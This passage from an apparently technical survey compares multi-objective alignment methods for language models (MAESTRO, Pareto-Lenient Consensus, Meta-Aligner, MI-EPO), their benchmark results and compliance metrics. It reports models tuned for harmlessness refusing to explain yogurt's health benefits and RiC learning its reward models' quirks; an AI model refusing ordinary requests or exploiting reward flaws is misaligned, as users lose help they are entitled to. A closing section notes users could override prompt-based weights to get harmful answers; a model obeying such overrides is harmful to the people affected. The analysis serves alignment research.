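2. It updates each parameter by αᵢ ← αᵢ exp(−η ĝᵢ), where ĝᵢ is the batch average of (Rⱼ − R̄)(log wⱼᵢ − E[log wᵢ]). Here R̄ is the average return and E[log wᵢ] is the expected value of log wᵢ under the current distribution.
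3. It draws 64 prompts with preferences from the new distribution and updates the language model.

With α = (1, 1), both expected values are −1. If a response to the vector (0.9, 0.1) has a return 0.2 below average, it adds −0.18 to the sum for objective 1 and 0.26 to the sum for objective 2. This raises α1 and lowers α2, so later vectors give objective 1 the larger weight more often.

A preference can have a low return even when more training wouldn't raise it. Suppose the best attainable return is 0.5 for a balanced preference and 0.9 for an extreme one. A model that scores 0.5 on the balanced preference and 0.6 on the extreme one can improve only on the extreme one, yet the update favours the balanced one. Measuring the gap to the best attainable return would fix this, but would require something like the MORLHF runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

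Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, HH-RLHF conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. They compared MAESTRO with MORLHF, Rewarded Soups, Bone Soup, RiC and Panacea. The table gives averages over five seeds. The worst return is the lowest weighted reward over the 11 preference vectors. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, summaries | Worst return, harmless–helpful | Worst return, humour–helpful | Worst return, summaries |
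|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |

The first two pairs are from BeaverTails, where MAESTRO leads by far more than the variation between seeds. On summaries, it ties with Bone Soup on hypervolume and comes fourth on worst return. The two summary rewards are nearly independent, so there is little trade-off to learn. The table leaves out MORLHF, and the claim that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it is based on plots of the Pareto fronts.

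MAESTRO also kept its lead when different reward models scored the same responses, while RiC's front collapsed. This suggests RiC had learned the quirks of its training rewards. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could also respond to requests for humour, and vice versa, with a range four to five times that of the starting model.

### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), a method designed to find better trade-offs. PLC doesn't let users change a model's trade-off after training. The preference weights are fixed for each training run, so its front of six trade-offs requires six separately trained models.

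The method assumes that training gets stuck because a penalty on one objective cancels the gains on the others. It therefore shrinks the penalty when the others gain enough. For a negative advantage Aₖ, let S be the sum of the other objectives' advantages, with their weights scaled to length one. If S is not negative, PLC multiplies Aₖ by

2 / (1 + exp(S/τ))

before computing the weighted sum. Consider the response with advantages of 1.0 and −0.8 that GD²PO would discard. With equal weights and τ = 0.5, the factor is 0.24 and the total rises from 0.10 to 0.40, so PLC reinforces the response. It can even reverse the sign. Advantages of 1.0 and −1.5 have a weighted total of −0.25, but PLC turns it into 0.32. Training then encourages a response that the user's own weights count as worse than average.

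The convergence proof assumes that advantages shrink towards zero near the solution, which makes the leniency fade. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the leniency may last much longer in practice and suggest reducing it on a schedule.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF with equal weights, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the responses from 0 to 10. PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, an average of 7.49. The averages were 7.03 for GAPO, 6.49 for RiC and 6.18 for Rewarded Soups. With 500 test prompts, PLC's lead over GAPO is too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, but the reported spread doesn't include variation between training runs. On BeaverTails, PLC's hypervolume was about 32% higher than RiC's.

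The results vary irregularly with τ. For humour and helpfulness, the summed rewards were 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. The training settings list τ = 0.5, which gave the lowest sum of the four.

### Two further single-model methods

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict preference weights from the prompt, while the language model learns to respond to those weights. Users can still supply their own weights. The method turns the weights w into a vector g(w) and adds it to the model's last hidden state, just before the model computes the token scores. For a given preference, this adds the same amount to a token's score at every position in every response. The vector can make refusal words more likely in general, but it can't directly make them more likely only when a request is dangerous. In the plotted results, Meta-Aligner's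 Pareto fronts were mostly better than those of RiC and Rewarded Soups.

MI-EPO addresses models whose responses change too little with the preference vector. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's rewards under different vectors overlapped heavily. They add a loss that makes each response less likely under a second, randomly drawn vector than under the one used to generate it. Hypervolume rose from 1.54 to 2.70 on a safety task, but only from 1.68 to 1.98 with Qwen3-8B and two objectives.

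The added loss rewards any difference between responses, even an irrelevant one, and separates nearly identical vectors as strongly as opposite ones. Only the DPO part links the differences to the right objectives. The MO-ODPO baseline here also uses a separate DPO loss for each objective, which doesn't match the description by Lee and colleagues, so it may not be the original method.

### Does the model do what the preference says?

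Hypervolume measures how good a model's set of trade-offs is, but not whether each user gets the trade-off they asked for. A model that gave its most helpful answers to users who asked for harmlessness, and its most harmless answers to users who asked for helpfulness, would have the same hypervolume as one that matched them correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Size of the region the models dominate | Front |
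| Inverted generational distance | Average distance from a reference front to the nearest model | Front |
| Maximum spread | Root mean square of the ranges of the rewards | Front |
| Inner product | Average of the weighted reward w·r over the preferences | Front and compliance together |
| Minimum return | Lowest w·r over the preferences | The worst-served user |
| Preference compliance | Average cosine of the angle between w and r | Compliance |
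| Conditional reward dispersion | Determinant of the rewards' covariance under one preference | Consistency |

None of these measures isolates how well a model follows the preference. A model whose rewards are (2, 2) whatever the preference has an inner product of 2, which is higher than that of a responsive model whose rewards move between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

The cosine has a similar weakness. Tan and colleagues report that PLC's compliance stayed above 0.9 on BeaverTails, but for the six preference vectors they used, a model that always earned the same positive reward on both objectives would average 0.90. The cosine also changes if a constant is added to a reward, and reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero. A model that maximises the weighted sum perfectly also need not earn rewards in proportion to the weights. Tan and colleagues name the lack of a standard test of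 compliance as a main limitation of the field.

A simple check that avoids these problems is to test, for two objectives, whether moving weight to the first ever lowers its score relative to the second's. This can't happen if the model maximises the weighted sum, with or without a KL penalty and wherever zero is set on each score's scale. Xu and colleagues observed that raising a weight in RiC sometimes lowered the corresponding score. A model can pass the check and still offer poor trade-offs, so the check complements hypervolume.

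### Can a few numbers say what people want?

Most people want a full answer to a harmless question and a refusal of a dangerous request. Fixed weights can achieve this if the rewards for answering and refusing differ between the two kinds of request. In the previous section's example, answering a risky request had a higher weighted sum than refusing only when the weight on helpfulness was above 0.6. Suppose that for a question about yogurt, a full answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 2. Answering is then better at any weight above 0.2, so with a weight of 0.4 it is better to answer the yogurt question and refuse the risky request.

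A flawed reward model can keep users from getting the trade-off they choose, because the language model learns what the reward model measures. Lee and colleagues found that models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training favoured this refusal, while another harmlessness model penalised it.

Fixed weights also fail when the trade-off a user wants depends on the request. Someone may welcome jokes while planning a party but not when asking about a diagnosis. If a joke adds 1 point of humour and lowers helpfulness by half a point in both cases, a model with fixed weights will favour the joke in both or in neither. Users can adjust the weights for each request, but they have to do this themselves.

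Meta-Aligner predicts weights for each prompt, but its network learns partly from the reward scores of the model's own responses. If a response scores higher on harmlessness than on helpfulness, the network learns to weight harmlessness more heavily for that prompt. These weights reflect how the model's responses scored, which may not match what the user wanted.

Preference weights are hard to interpret, because the effect of a setting such as "80% harmless" depends on the scales of the reward models. Users also cannot use weights to set a firm rule, such as never revealing private information, or to request a quality for which the developer has no reward.

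### Should users be able to turn harmlessness down?

A user who puts no weight on harmlessness is asking for a model that answers dangerous requests as helpfully as it can. In the GAPO experiments, training on the helpfulness reward alone left most responses harmful. For multi-objective decoding, Shi and colleagues even allow negative weights, as long as the weights sum to one. A negative weight on harmlessness steers the system toward harmful responses.

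The risk depends on who controls the weights on the objectives. In merging and multi-objective decoding, a company can keep these weights on its own servers, but anyone who has the separate models can combine them with any weights they like. In prompt-based methods, the weights are ordinary text, so a user might be able to override the company's instruction by typing a new one. If training included weight vectors that put no weight on harmlessness, the model has been trained to answer without regard to harm, and hiding the control doesn't remove that behaviour.

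Developers could train only on vectors with a minimum weight on harmlessness, but that doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In the risky-request example, a minimum of 0.3 still allows the full answer, and only a minimum above 0.4 rules it out. If the full answer's helpfulness score were 6 instead of 3, the minimum would have to exceed about 0.54.

A limit on harm, as in Safe RLHF, fits this purpose better because it doesn't depend on the user's weights. Users could then freely weight qualities such as humour, length and detail. The limit would have to hold for every preference vector users can choose. Safe RLHF constrains only the average harm, so a model could meet the limit overall while exceeding it for users with unusual preferences.
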